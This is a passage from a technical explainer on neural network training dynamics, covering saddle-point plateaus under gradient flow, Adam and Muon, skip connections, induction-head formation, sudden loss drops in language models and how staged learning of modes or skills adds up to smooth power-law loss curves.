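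The loss curve still starts fairly flat. If the five weights start near zero, their product is t⁵, where t is the fraction of training time elapsed, so it is only 0.03 halfway through. The product's rise from 10% to 90% of its final value takes about 35% of the total time, compared with half a percent under gradient flow from starting weights of 0.1. Depth alone therefore still gives a slow start and a faster finish, but not the extremely long plateau.

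Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, study a family of methods between these two. Each weight moves at a speed equal to the size of its gradient raised to the power q − 1, so q = 2 is gradient flow and q = 1 is sign descent. They use diagonal linear networks with a chain of D weights for each input. If those weights are equal, their product u grows near zero in proportion to

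u^(q(D−1)/D).

The wait grows without limit as the starting value approaches zero if the exponent is 1 or more, which is true of gradient flow whenever D is at least 2. Sign descent always has an exponent below 1, so its wait stays finite.

They then fine-tuned pretrained networks, four times on images and once on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the validation accuracy in per cent.

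| Model and task | SGD, small learning rate | SGD, larger tuned rate | Adam, small learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-18, Flowers | 1.2 | 62.1 | 80.5 |
| ViT-large, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| ViT-large, Flowers | 1.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 43.9 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

Jacobs and colleagues attribute the gap between the outer columns to saddle points. As further evidence, they measured the curvature of the loss where ResNet-18 ended up on CIFAR-10, and found fewer and weaker downward-curving directions after Adam than after SGD with a small learning rate. But with a small learning rate, SGD takes much smaller steps than Adam, and with a larger one it nearly matches Adam in four of the five rows. A network whose weights had barely changed for any reason would also score badly and end up where the loss curves downward in some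 directions. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theory but don't rule out other explanations. Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights rather than tiny random ones.

The diagonal network also makes Adam look more effective than it would in an ordinary network, because each mode has its own weights. In an ordinary matrix, every weight contributes to many modes, so rescaling each weight separately doesn't rescale each mode separately. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) looked for quantities that stay constant during training under a simplified Adam. They found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except |a| − |b| when the network has just two weights, a and b. We therefore can't use the balance between layers to reduce each mode to a single equation, as we did under gradient flow. Adam also doesn't eliminate plateaus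 in small transformers, where Gopalani and Hu saw them with both Adam and plain SGD.

### Muon and the order of learning

Muon takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's gradient, sets every nonzero singular value to 1, and subtracts the result times the learning rate from the weights. Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and all their weights are at 0.01. The gradient then has singular values of about 0.04 and 0.01, so gradient descent moves the strong mode four times as far as the weak one, while Muon moves both equally.

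Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, work out what follows for a product of two matrices. Once the weights have aligned with the modes, gradient flow follows the same pair of equations for a and b as in the two-layer solution. Under Muon, a and b both grow at speed 1 as long as ab is below the target s. If they start equal and tiny, they reach √s at about t = √s, which is t = 1 for the mode with target 1 and t = 2 for the mode with target 4. The table gives the times at which each mode reaches half its target. Times are comparable only under the same rule, because the weights move different amounts per unit of time under the two rules.

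| Starting value of a and b | Gradient flow, target 4 | Gradient flow, target 1 | Muon, target 4 | Muon, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 2.48 | 9.21 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Under Muon with a starting scale of 0.01, the loss falls from 8.50 to 7.27 at t = 0.5, 4.44 at t = 1 and 1.48 at t = 1.5, without levelling off when the weak mode is fully learned. The starting scale has almost no effect, and the network learns the two modes in parallel.

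Mode strength still matters before the weights align. Rhee and colleagues calculate this for a network that can learn only one of two modes. After a time of 100 times the starting scale, the misalignment with the stronger mode has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001 if that mode is four times as strong as the other, but only to about 0.3 if it is 10% stronger. A narrow network can therefore still learn the strongest modes, and a smaller starting scale makes it align sooner. Muon's steps don't shrink near the target unless the learning rate falls, so at a fixed learning rate the weights keep bouncing around the target.

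Their analysis leaves out momentum, which averages recent gradients, and the approximation that practical Muon uses in place of an exact decomposition. This approximation applies a polynomial to the gradient matrix five times. With the coefficients in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (Long, Gu and Xie, 2026), it raises a direction's relative size from 0.1 to 0.71 and from 0.001 to 0.47, but from 0.00001 to only 0.005. Practical Muon therefore brings most directions to similar sizes but leaves extremely weak ones much smaller.

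Long and colleagues also argue that Adam can get stuck where Muon doesn't. If the useful signal is spread thinly over a large matrix, noise dominates each weight's gradient. Adam divides by the size of that noise, so the useful part of each step stays tiny. In their model, Adam's escape time grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of weights in the matrix, while Muon's doesn't grow with size. This result depends on strong assumptions about the signal and the noise. They also pretrained a language model with 160 million parameters and saw lower loss and higher-rank weights with Muon, but neither measurement isolates an escape from a saddle point.

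### What the staged order was good for

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that removing the stages has a drawback. A network that learns one mode at a time reaches simple solutions before complicated ones, and may learn a shared rule before it has the capacity to memorise separate cases.

Their clearest test uses a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats, all connected through one hidden matrix. The task is to map four numbers to four vectors, and each input format encodes the numbers differently. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. SGD and a simplified Muon both fit these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about four, the minimum for the task. The network trained with simplified Muon had a hidden matrix of higher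 rank and failed on most of those 35.

They found something similar in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, which learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD it could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not. Presenting the data in a staged order didn't help when training with Muon, but making the weights learn in a staged order did, which is good evidence that the order of learning matters.

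The bias towards simple solutions favours strong features, whether or not they are the right ones. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit included a pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD relied on it instead, and Muon did better on images without the pixel.

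It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Dragutinović and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, was trained with Muon, but their own tests are small. They also mainly compare Muon with SGD, which they concede nobody yet knows how to use for large-scale training.

They also extend the theory to the linear attention model described earlier, in which gradient flow learned four input directions one head at a time. With very long sequences and aligned starting weights, simplified Muon trains all the heads together and learns a direction of variance λ in time proportional to λ^(−1/3). For variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the relative times are 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, compared with 1, 1.8, 4 and 16 under gradient flow. The direction with the greatest variance still finishes first, because it needs the smallest weights in this model. The earlier result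 that weak modes finish first therefore applies to matrix products with given targets, but does not hold for Muon in general.

### Skip connections move the saddle point

With a skip connection, a linear layer computes (I + A)x instead of Ax, where I is the identity matrix. A network of such layers, called a residual network, passes its input through unchanged when all the weights are zero.

*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) shows that writing each layer as I + A, where I is the identity and A is learned, removes the saddle point at zero. The gradient for one layer is the remaining error multiplied by the factors I + A of all the other layers. If every A shrinks every nonzero input, it can't cancel the identity, so multiplying by these factors can't turn a nonzero error into zero, and the gradient is zero only when the error is. With two layers of one weight each and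 a target of 2, the loss is (2 − (1 + a)(1 + b))². At a = b = 0 its slope with respect to each weight is −2, so training makes progress from the first step.

However, the saddle point still exists at a = b = −1. If the target is −1 and training again starts at a = b = 0, the two weights stay equal, so the output (1 + a)² can never become negative, and training ends at the saddle point with an output of zero. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (2020) describes a residual start at zero as equivalent to starting a plain linear network from identity matrices. Such starts can be very slow for some targets. In *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, Wu, Wang and Ma (2019) designed an asymmetric start to avoid the paths into saddle points. They compare its training time, which grows like the cube of the depth, with a known training time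 for near-identity starts that grows exponentially with depth.

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, conclude that skip connections help linear networks only by moving the usual starting weights farther from singularities. In nonlinear networks, they also let a unit with zero weights pass on a signal and make two units with identical weights behave differently, because each unit has its own skip input. To isolate this second effect, Orhan and Pitkow subtracted the identity from the starting weights of a 30-layer ReLU network with skip connections, which should have cancelled the benefit of a better starting point. The network trained only slightly worse. A linear residual network therefore probably understates how much skip connections shorten plateaus in the networks used in practice.

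### The products that remain inside a block

A transformer's skip connections go around whole blocks, and each block contains a product of matrices. If a block with two weights computes x + abx and the target is 2x, the loss is (2 − 1 − ab)² = (1 − ab)². This is the same loss as that of the two-weight network used to introduce the plateau, so the skip connection does not remove the plateau for a and b.

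Stacking such blocks doesn't lengthen the wait much. With 50 blocks, the output is a product of 50 factors of the form 1 + ab, all close to 1 at the start, so each pair of weights grows almost as if it were alone. The wait is therefore logarithmic, as in a network with two weights, even though this network has 100 in a row. This suggests that the relevant depth in a transformer is the number of matrices multiplied within a block, which is two for the value-output path in attention and four when the query and key matrices are included.

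Marcotte and colleagues provide some support for this. They prove that, under gradient flow, a residual block conserves the same quantities as the block without its skip connection, so the layers inside it stay balanced as they would in a plain network. In convolutional residual networks, they found no such conserved quantity linking neighbouring layers in different blocks.

Normalisation can remove small factors too. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so that 0.001 and −0.001 become roughly 1 and −1. If it comes directly after a matrix, the matrix's size no longer affects the signal, so the matrix should no longer count as a layer that starts small. Orhan and Pitkow found a related benefit in a 30-layer network without skip connections, where one normalisation layer in the middle largely stopped gradients from shrinking. But many language models normalise only the input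 to each block. Their query and key matrices then receive inputs of ordinary size, and nothing rescales the product of the two matrices. This too is an inference from the architecture, not a measurement of plateaus.

### Between lazy and feature learning

How small a language model's starting weights are depends on its parametrisation, the rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates to the model's size. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several parametrisations in transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. They trained the models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

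One family of rules for scaling networks with depth multiplies each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers, and adjusts the learning rate to match. Suppose a block adds L^(−α)·W₂W₁h to its input h, where W₁ and W₂ are single numbers. A training step changes each weight by about L^(α−1). The resulting change in the output is the sum of a part that is linear in the weight changes and a part that contains their product. The product part makes learning in one layer affect learning in the other, and its size relative to the linear part is about L^(α−1). With 100 layers and α = 0.5, this ratio is about 0.1, so each block learns almost as it would in the lazy regime. With α = 1, the ratio stays at about 1 for any depth.

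Dey and colleagues call the rule with α = 1 CompleteP. It reached the same loss as μP, a standard rule, with 11.8% less computation at the best model shape and 34.4% less at 179 layers. Their result means that ordinary choices can push individual blocks of a deep language model towards lazy learning, even when the model's representations as a whole change a lot.

None of these initialisation rules starts a model close to zero. Their best-shaped large model has a width of 1,984 and attention heads of size 64. If the entries of a query matrix start with a variance of 1/1,984, an input direction of length 1 enters the query with a length of about √(64/1,984), or 0.18. If we use this length as the layer scale in the two-matrix escape law, the wait is 1.7/s, shorter than the 2.2/s that the rise takes. On this rough estimate, small weights alone would hardly produce a visible plateau for a strong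 mode. A long plateau would need a very weak mode or, as in the clamping experiments on induction heads, a computation that helps little until other parts of the model are in place.

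## What plateaus and jumps appear when language models are trained?

The best-documented jump in language model pretraining happens early, when a model starts to copy patterns from earlier in the text. The total loss falls steadily even before the jump, then falls faster for a while. Researchers have found plateaus mainly in narrower measurements, such as the loss on facts about particular people, or in small models trained on a single task.

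### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and remained there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

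Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was 1% or 2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, the only period in which it became steeper instead of flattening as loss curves normally do. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and gained little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each large model, so they concede that the shared timing is weaker evidence there. They also tested the connection directly by changing the attention calculation so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key. This lets a single layer form an induction head. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they had without the change. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction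 heads after training removed almost all in-context learning, but the researchers have no such test for their largest models.

A model can change sharply overall even if no single head does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction gradually and the jump came from their combined effect.

### Predicting when induction heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and added published Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head by how strongly it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The number of training steps before this score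 shoots up is proportional to

B^(−0.37)·C^(−0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling C cuts the number of steps by about 35%. But each step then processes twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens rises by 30%. Doubling B cuts the steps by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

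The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this agreement is automatic, because B and C enter both counts and their product ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The fitted exponents are more informative than the correlation.

Aoyama and colleagues kept B and C fixed and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. With less repetition, induction heads formed at the same time but were weaker. In another experiment, they generated text from real word-pair statistics and controlled how often a token returned after an earlier appearance and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were returns and half of these had the same successor, but not when half of the tokens were returns and only 10% of these had the same successor. Both texts contained equally many complete repeats,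 but in the second, copying the earlier successor would usually have been wrong.

These results disagree with two from synthetic tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, longer sequences lengthened the plateau before an induction head formed, whereas in natural text longer sequences reduced the number of steps before one formed. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task and suggest that longer stretches of natural text help because they contain more repetition. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that repetition changed how strong the heads were but not when they formed.

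The other disagreement is about model size. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string earlier, and that the timing varied a lot between random seeds. But they recorded when the right token became the model's top prediction on a single prompt, which is a more demanding test than whether some head attends to the right place. A small model might form the head as early as a large one but take much longer for that head to outweigh other influences on the prediction. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, accuracy on repeated sequences did rise slightly later than the attention score.

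### Grammar in a masked language model

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports a larger change in the total loss. The model was BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It was trained on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. Every run had a steep drop in the loss, spanning 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

Two other changes accompanied the drop. First, some attention heads abruptly started to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The paper measures this by deriving a sentence diagram from the attention weights and counting how many words it connects to the right parent. That score spiked and then levelled off while the loss was still falling. Scores then improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence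 a higher probability.

The researchers tested whether the attention pattern was necessary by adding a loss term that penalised attention between grammatical neighbours. With this penalty, neither change clearly occurred, and the model ended up with a higher loss and poor grammar. The penalty might have interfered with other uses of the same attention links, so the experiment doesn't isolate grammar perfectly, but it is much better evidence than a comparison of finished models. Across random seeds, the amount of grammatical attention in a finished model didn't correlate with its abilities.

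The penalty also revealed a competing way to reduce the loss. The penalised model's loss curve broke at about 6,000 steps, earlier than usual. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model outperformed an ordinary one after 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. So the timing of this jump depends partly on what else the model could be learning.

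### A plateau before the first facts

In one controlled setting, the loss on a particular kind of token does stop falling. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a university and an employer. Every biography used freshly chosen sentence templates in a random order. The test used templates the model had never seen with that person, so the model had to learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

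A model that has learned the possible answers but nothing about the individuals can only guess. With 200 equally likely universities, its loss on the university is ln 200, or 5.3. The same calculation averaged over all six attributes gives a loss of about 6.8. The transformer reached this loss very early and stayed there until it began to associate people with their attributes. The loss then fell gradually, so this clear plateau did not end in an especially sharp jump.

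The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. Training could be near a saddle point, or the model might need to train on several biographies of the same person before it can link the attributes to that person. They think the proportionality supports the second explanation. This relationship doesn't exclude the first, since escaping a saddle point also takes longer when the signal from each person is weaker.

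They also found that the model's attention to the person's name when predicting an attribute rose steadily during the plateau. To test whether this mattered, they retrained the model from its original weights, using the attention patterns of a saved checkpoint throughout. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. This agrees with Gopalani and Hu's results on small transformers with fixed attention maps.

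Attention patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attends to the words that show which attribute comes next, which helps it guess from the right list but draws attention away from the name. Zucchet and colleagues argue that prediction errors then produce little useful gradient at the name, so the rest of the model can't store the association. Recurrent networks, which have no attention, also went through the three phases, so the difficulty may lie in connecting the name to the answer, whichever mechanism the architecture uses.

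The length of the plateau depended considerably on how often each person appeared in the data. If some people appear much more often than others, the model can form the necessary connections on them first. The plateau was shortest when the frequency of the i-th person was proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the hundredth person appears about a twenty-fifth as often as the first. However, the rare people then take longer to learn. Training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards gave a short plateau and more knowledge at the end. When the model learned its first facts, it also started to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data.

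### An order shared by different models

The experiments so far each follow one or two abilities, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks included copying a word, forming a plural, naming a country's capital and drawing a simple logical conclusion. Thirty-eight of the 91 were combinations, such as translating a word and then writing it backwards.

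For each model, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which its accuracy on each task passed 80%, then compared the order of tasks between models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Copying and simple questions about who a word refers to came first. Changes of case, changes of word form and translation followed, and harder reasoning and combined tasks tended to come last. The researchers call the hypothesis that language models generally learn tasks in a similar order the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

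The agreement is impressive because the model families were trained on different data, but it depends on how success is defined. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading, since a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. Their main measure also has a weakness, because tasks that a model never learned were all tied for last place, so two models' failures on the same tasks counted as agreement.

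They also predicted that models would learn combined tasks after their parts. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19, the combination was learned before one of its parts, and in 3, before both. Some of the agreement would appear even if learning one skill did not help a model learn another. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the combination.

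Stronger evidence for a connection comes from the models' internal activity. Liu and colleagues averaged the activations a model produced when it performed each task correctly. They then used tasks with similar averages to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they based the predictions only on simple tasks, the errors were larger for every model. Combined tasks therefore seem to share something that isn't present in their separate parts.

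The study used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so it provides much better evidence of the order in which skills appear than of how abruptly they appear. It also provides little evidence about plateaus, because accuracy on a task can stay at zero while the model gets closer to the right answer.

### Useful features on a flat loss curve

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such hidden progress in transformers that each learned a single algorithm. Their 18,544 training runs covered ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. No model saw the same example twice.

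In six of the ten tasks, the best loss achieved with a given amount of computation fell slowly and then quickly as computation increased. For addition and three other tasks, it was almost constant and then suddenly fell close to zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point, it declined gradually before falling more steeply. These jumps appear as scale increases, but the loss also dropped suddenly within single runs, so the results are relevant to plateaus over training time.

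Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the models had already learned parts of the algorithm during the slow phase. For each intermediate quantity, such as the carry in addition, they trained a linear classifier to read it from the model's activations. Several quantities could be read before the loss started to fall, and the researchers call these quiet features. Others could be read only during or after the drop.

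In binary addition, a feature can be necessary and still not reduce the loss. Each bit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the carry are 1. Suppose a model has computed that the first input bit and the carry are both 1, but can't yet use the second input bit. The answer bit then equals the second input bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss on the answer bit is still 0.69, the same as without any of the three bits.

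A classifier can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed each feature's direction from the activations and checked whether this did more damage than removing a random direction.

| Task and feature | Size of input | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, carry | 16 bits | −41 |
| Addition, carry | 32 bits | −50 |
| Addition, carry | 64 bits | −75 |
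| Addition, next bit of the first number | 16 bits | 0 |
| Addition, next bit of the first number | 32 bits | −93 |
| Addition, next bit of the first number | 64 bits | −6 |
| Multiplication, carry | 16 bits | −20 |
| Breadth-first search, list of points waiting to be explored | 11 points | −44 |

The models clearly depend on the carry, but the results for the next input bit are erratic, perhaps because some models store the same information in more than one place. The removals also don't show that a quiet feature causes the later drop, since they test only whether a model uses the feature, not how its formation affects training. In many cases the classifiers became less accurate again after the drop, which suggests that models trained with more computation represent the quantity differently.

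### Can the score create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing score can make a smooth improvement with model size look abrupt. Their objection applies equally to jumps during training. If a model gets each token of the earlier ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token, p | Average number of tokens right | Whole answer right | Cross-entropy per token |
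|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49. A graph of the whole-answer score would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, while the average number of correct tokens would rise steadily. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted reported jumps with continuous measures, but they acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist.

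Continuous measures don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same was true of two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer). But the pretraining loss falls slowly late in training, so an ability that depends sharply on it can still take a long time to develop.

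A graph of a single token's probability can hide earlier progress. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token in the repetition task rose suddenly to about 0.6. If it had first risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss on that token would already have halved from 9.2 to 4.6, but the graph would still have looked flat. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the experiments, is therefore only partly right to argue that the jump can't be an artefact of scoring because probability is continuous. The final rise is harder to attribute to scoring. A rise from 0.02 to 0.6 between two checkpoints, for instance, would cut the loss from 3.9 to 0.5. By transferring attention patterns to the earlier checkpoint, Baherwani and colleagues also showed that something specific had changed inside the model.

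The most convincing observations are therefore those that researchers made in the loss itself or in the model's internal workings.

| Observation | What the loss did | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Total loss fell faster for a while | Yes, it is visible in the loss and in attention |
| Grammar in BERT | Total loss dropped steeply | Yes, and continuous grammar scores show it too |
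| Facts in invented biographies | Loss on the facts stalled, then fell gradually | Yes, the plateau is in the loss |
| Repeated strings in Pythia | Models with similar total loss differed in this ability | The leap does, but the flatness before it may not |
| Order of 91 tasks | Not part of the comparison | The order is informative, but it says little about abruptness |
| Algorithms | Stalled or fell slowly, then fell fast, in six of ten tasks | Yes, it is visible in the loss |

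Even the changes that survive the objection are abrupt only compared with the rest of training. The drop in BERT's loss took tens of thousands of steps, and induction heads took billions of tokens to form in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

### Why grokking is a different curve

In grokking, the plateau comes after the network has fitted its training data. In the standard experiment, a small network sees the same arithmetic problems many times. It soon answers them correctly, but its accuracy on new problems stays close to chance until much later, when it rises sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual explanation, which is that the network first memorises the answers while a general method develops gradually alongside and eventually takes over, helped by weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. In the plateaus of deep linear networks, by contrast,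 the training loss itself is still high. The difference matters for language models because the models in Naidu and colleagues' experiments, like many in pretraining, see most examples only once. They can't reach a low training loss by memorising answers in advance, so their losses on training data and new data fall together.

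## How can the total loss fall smoothly if learning happens in steps?

A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, even when individual abilities appear abruptly. After an early phase, the loss roughly follows a power law, L = E + c·t^(−γ), where t is training time and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. With γ = 1/3, for example, eight times as much training halves the part of the loss above E. A linear network with many modes produces the same kind of curve, although it learns each mode in a separate step.

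### Adding up the modes

Suppose that mode k has strength k^(−a), so a task has a few strong modes and a long tail of weak ones. A two-layer linear network learns a mode of strength s at about t = ln(s/u₀)/(2s), where u₀ is the starting strength. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time of mode k is roughly proportional to k^a. If we measure time in units of the first mode's learning time, the network has learned about n = t^(1/a) modes by time t. The remaining loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of all the others:

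½ Σ k^(−2a) over k > n ≈ n^(1−2a) / (2(2a − 1)).

Substituting t^(1/a) for n shows that the loss falls as

t^(−(2a−1)/a).

For a = 1, this is 1/t. The exponent approaches 2 for large a. We need a > ½ because otherwise the initial loss grows without limit as we add modes.

The steps disappear from the total curve for two reasons. First, later steps remove a smaller share of the remaining loss. Step n removes about (2a − 1)/n of it, so for a = 1 the hundredth step removes only 1%. Second, later steps overlap. As the two-layer solution showed, a mode's rise from 10% to 90% takes a fixed share of its learning time for a given s/u₀, about a third when s/u₀ is one million. The table shows the first five modes for a = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, with a starting loss of 0.82.

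| Mode | Half-learning time | Rise from 10% to 90% | Loss after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 10.9 to 15.3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 15.8 to 22.4 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 20.5 to 29.3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 25.0 to 36.0 | 0.09 |

Only the first three steps are distinct. The fourth mode starts to rise before the third has finished, and when the network is halfway through learning the thirtieth, about 15 modes are rising at once. Reducing u₀ to 10⁻¹² still separates only six steps.

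Depth does more to keep the steps separate. With three matrices and the same starting strength of 0.000001, the depth law predicts about 18 separate steps, because the waits are much longer than the rises. The exponent stays the same, since the wait is still proportional to 1/s.

### Skills in place of modes

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation for language models without assuming a linear network. It assumes that a model has to acquire many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to this share, the loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)), where t is the number of training steps. If each quantum also takes up the same number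 of parameters, the loss of fully trained models falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters.

In one experiment, a ReLU network had to learn 500 parity tasks whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly.

The results for language models were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. If so, a single step poorly describes how the model learns to predict a typical token. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps, although it predicts the exponent for model size well.

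The quantization model assumes that skills arrive abruptly and doesn't derive this from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it for the parity tasks, using the sum of terms aₖbₖgₖ(x) described in the introduction. Each product aₖbₖ follows the two-layer sigmoid, with its growth rate multiplied by the task's frequency. This gives the same exponents as the quantization model. To match the real two-layer network in the test described earlier, they slow these equations down by a factor of 22.

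*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani et al., 2025) proves a comparable result for a network that has to learn its own features. The target is a sum of nonlinear functions, each depending on one direction in the input space, and the p-th function has strength p^(−β). The network learns the p-th function at a time proportional to p^β, which gives the same exponent as for linear modes. In this proof, as the number of inputs grows, each transition takes up a vanishing share of the time needed to learn its function. The loss curve therefore looks smooth mainly because the later steps are small, not because they overlap. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, orthogonal directions, and functions with an information exponent above 2, so that each has its own long plateau.

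| Model | Learning time of part k | Exponent of the loss | Setting that gives 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, strengths k^(−a) | k^a | (2a − 1)/a | a = 0.6 |
| Quanta or parity tasks, frequencies k^(−(α+1)) | k^(α+1) | α/(α + 1) | α = 0.5 |
| Nonlinear features, strengths k^(−β) | k^β | (2β − 1)/β | β = 0.6 |

We can't tell which model is right from a power law in the total loss, because each model has an adjustable exponent in its data.

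### A power law without a staircase

A linear network can also produce a power law with hardly any steps. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies networks with one output, whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. With one output, the network has only one mode, so it escapes the saddle point at zero once. It then fits the input directions gradually, starting with those that vary most.

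If the variances and the correct weights both follow power laws, a single matrix has a loss that falls as t^(−p), where p is smaller when more of the target lies in directions with little variance. With L matrices, and time counted from the end of the escape, the loss falls as

t^(−pL/(1 + p(L−1))) if p is below 1.

For p = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 with one matrix, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. If p is above 1, depth doesn't change the exponent. Depth raises the exponent for a difficult target because the weights must keep growing. As they grow, each layer passes larger gradients to the others, which speeds up the rest of training. For an easy target, the weights stop growing early, so this acceleration ends.

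Watanabe and colleagues also saw faster decay with depth on a regression task built from a benchmark image dataset, for which they estimated p at about 0.48. ReLU networks behaved similarly, but the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

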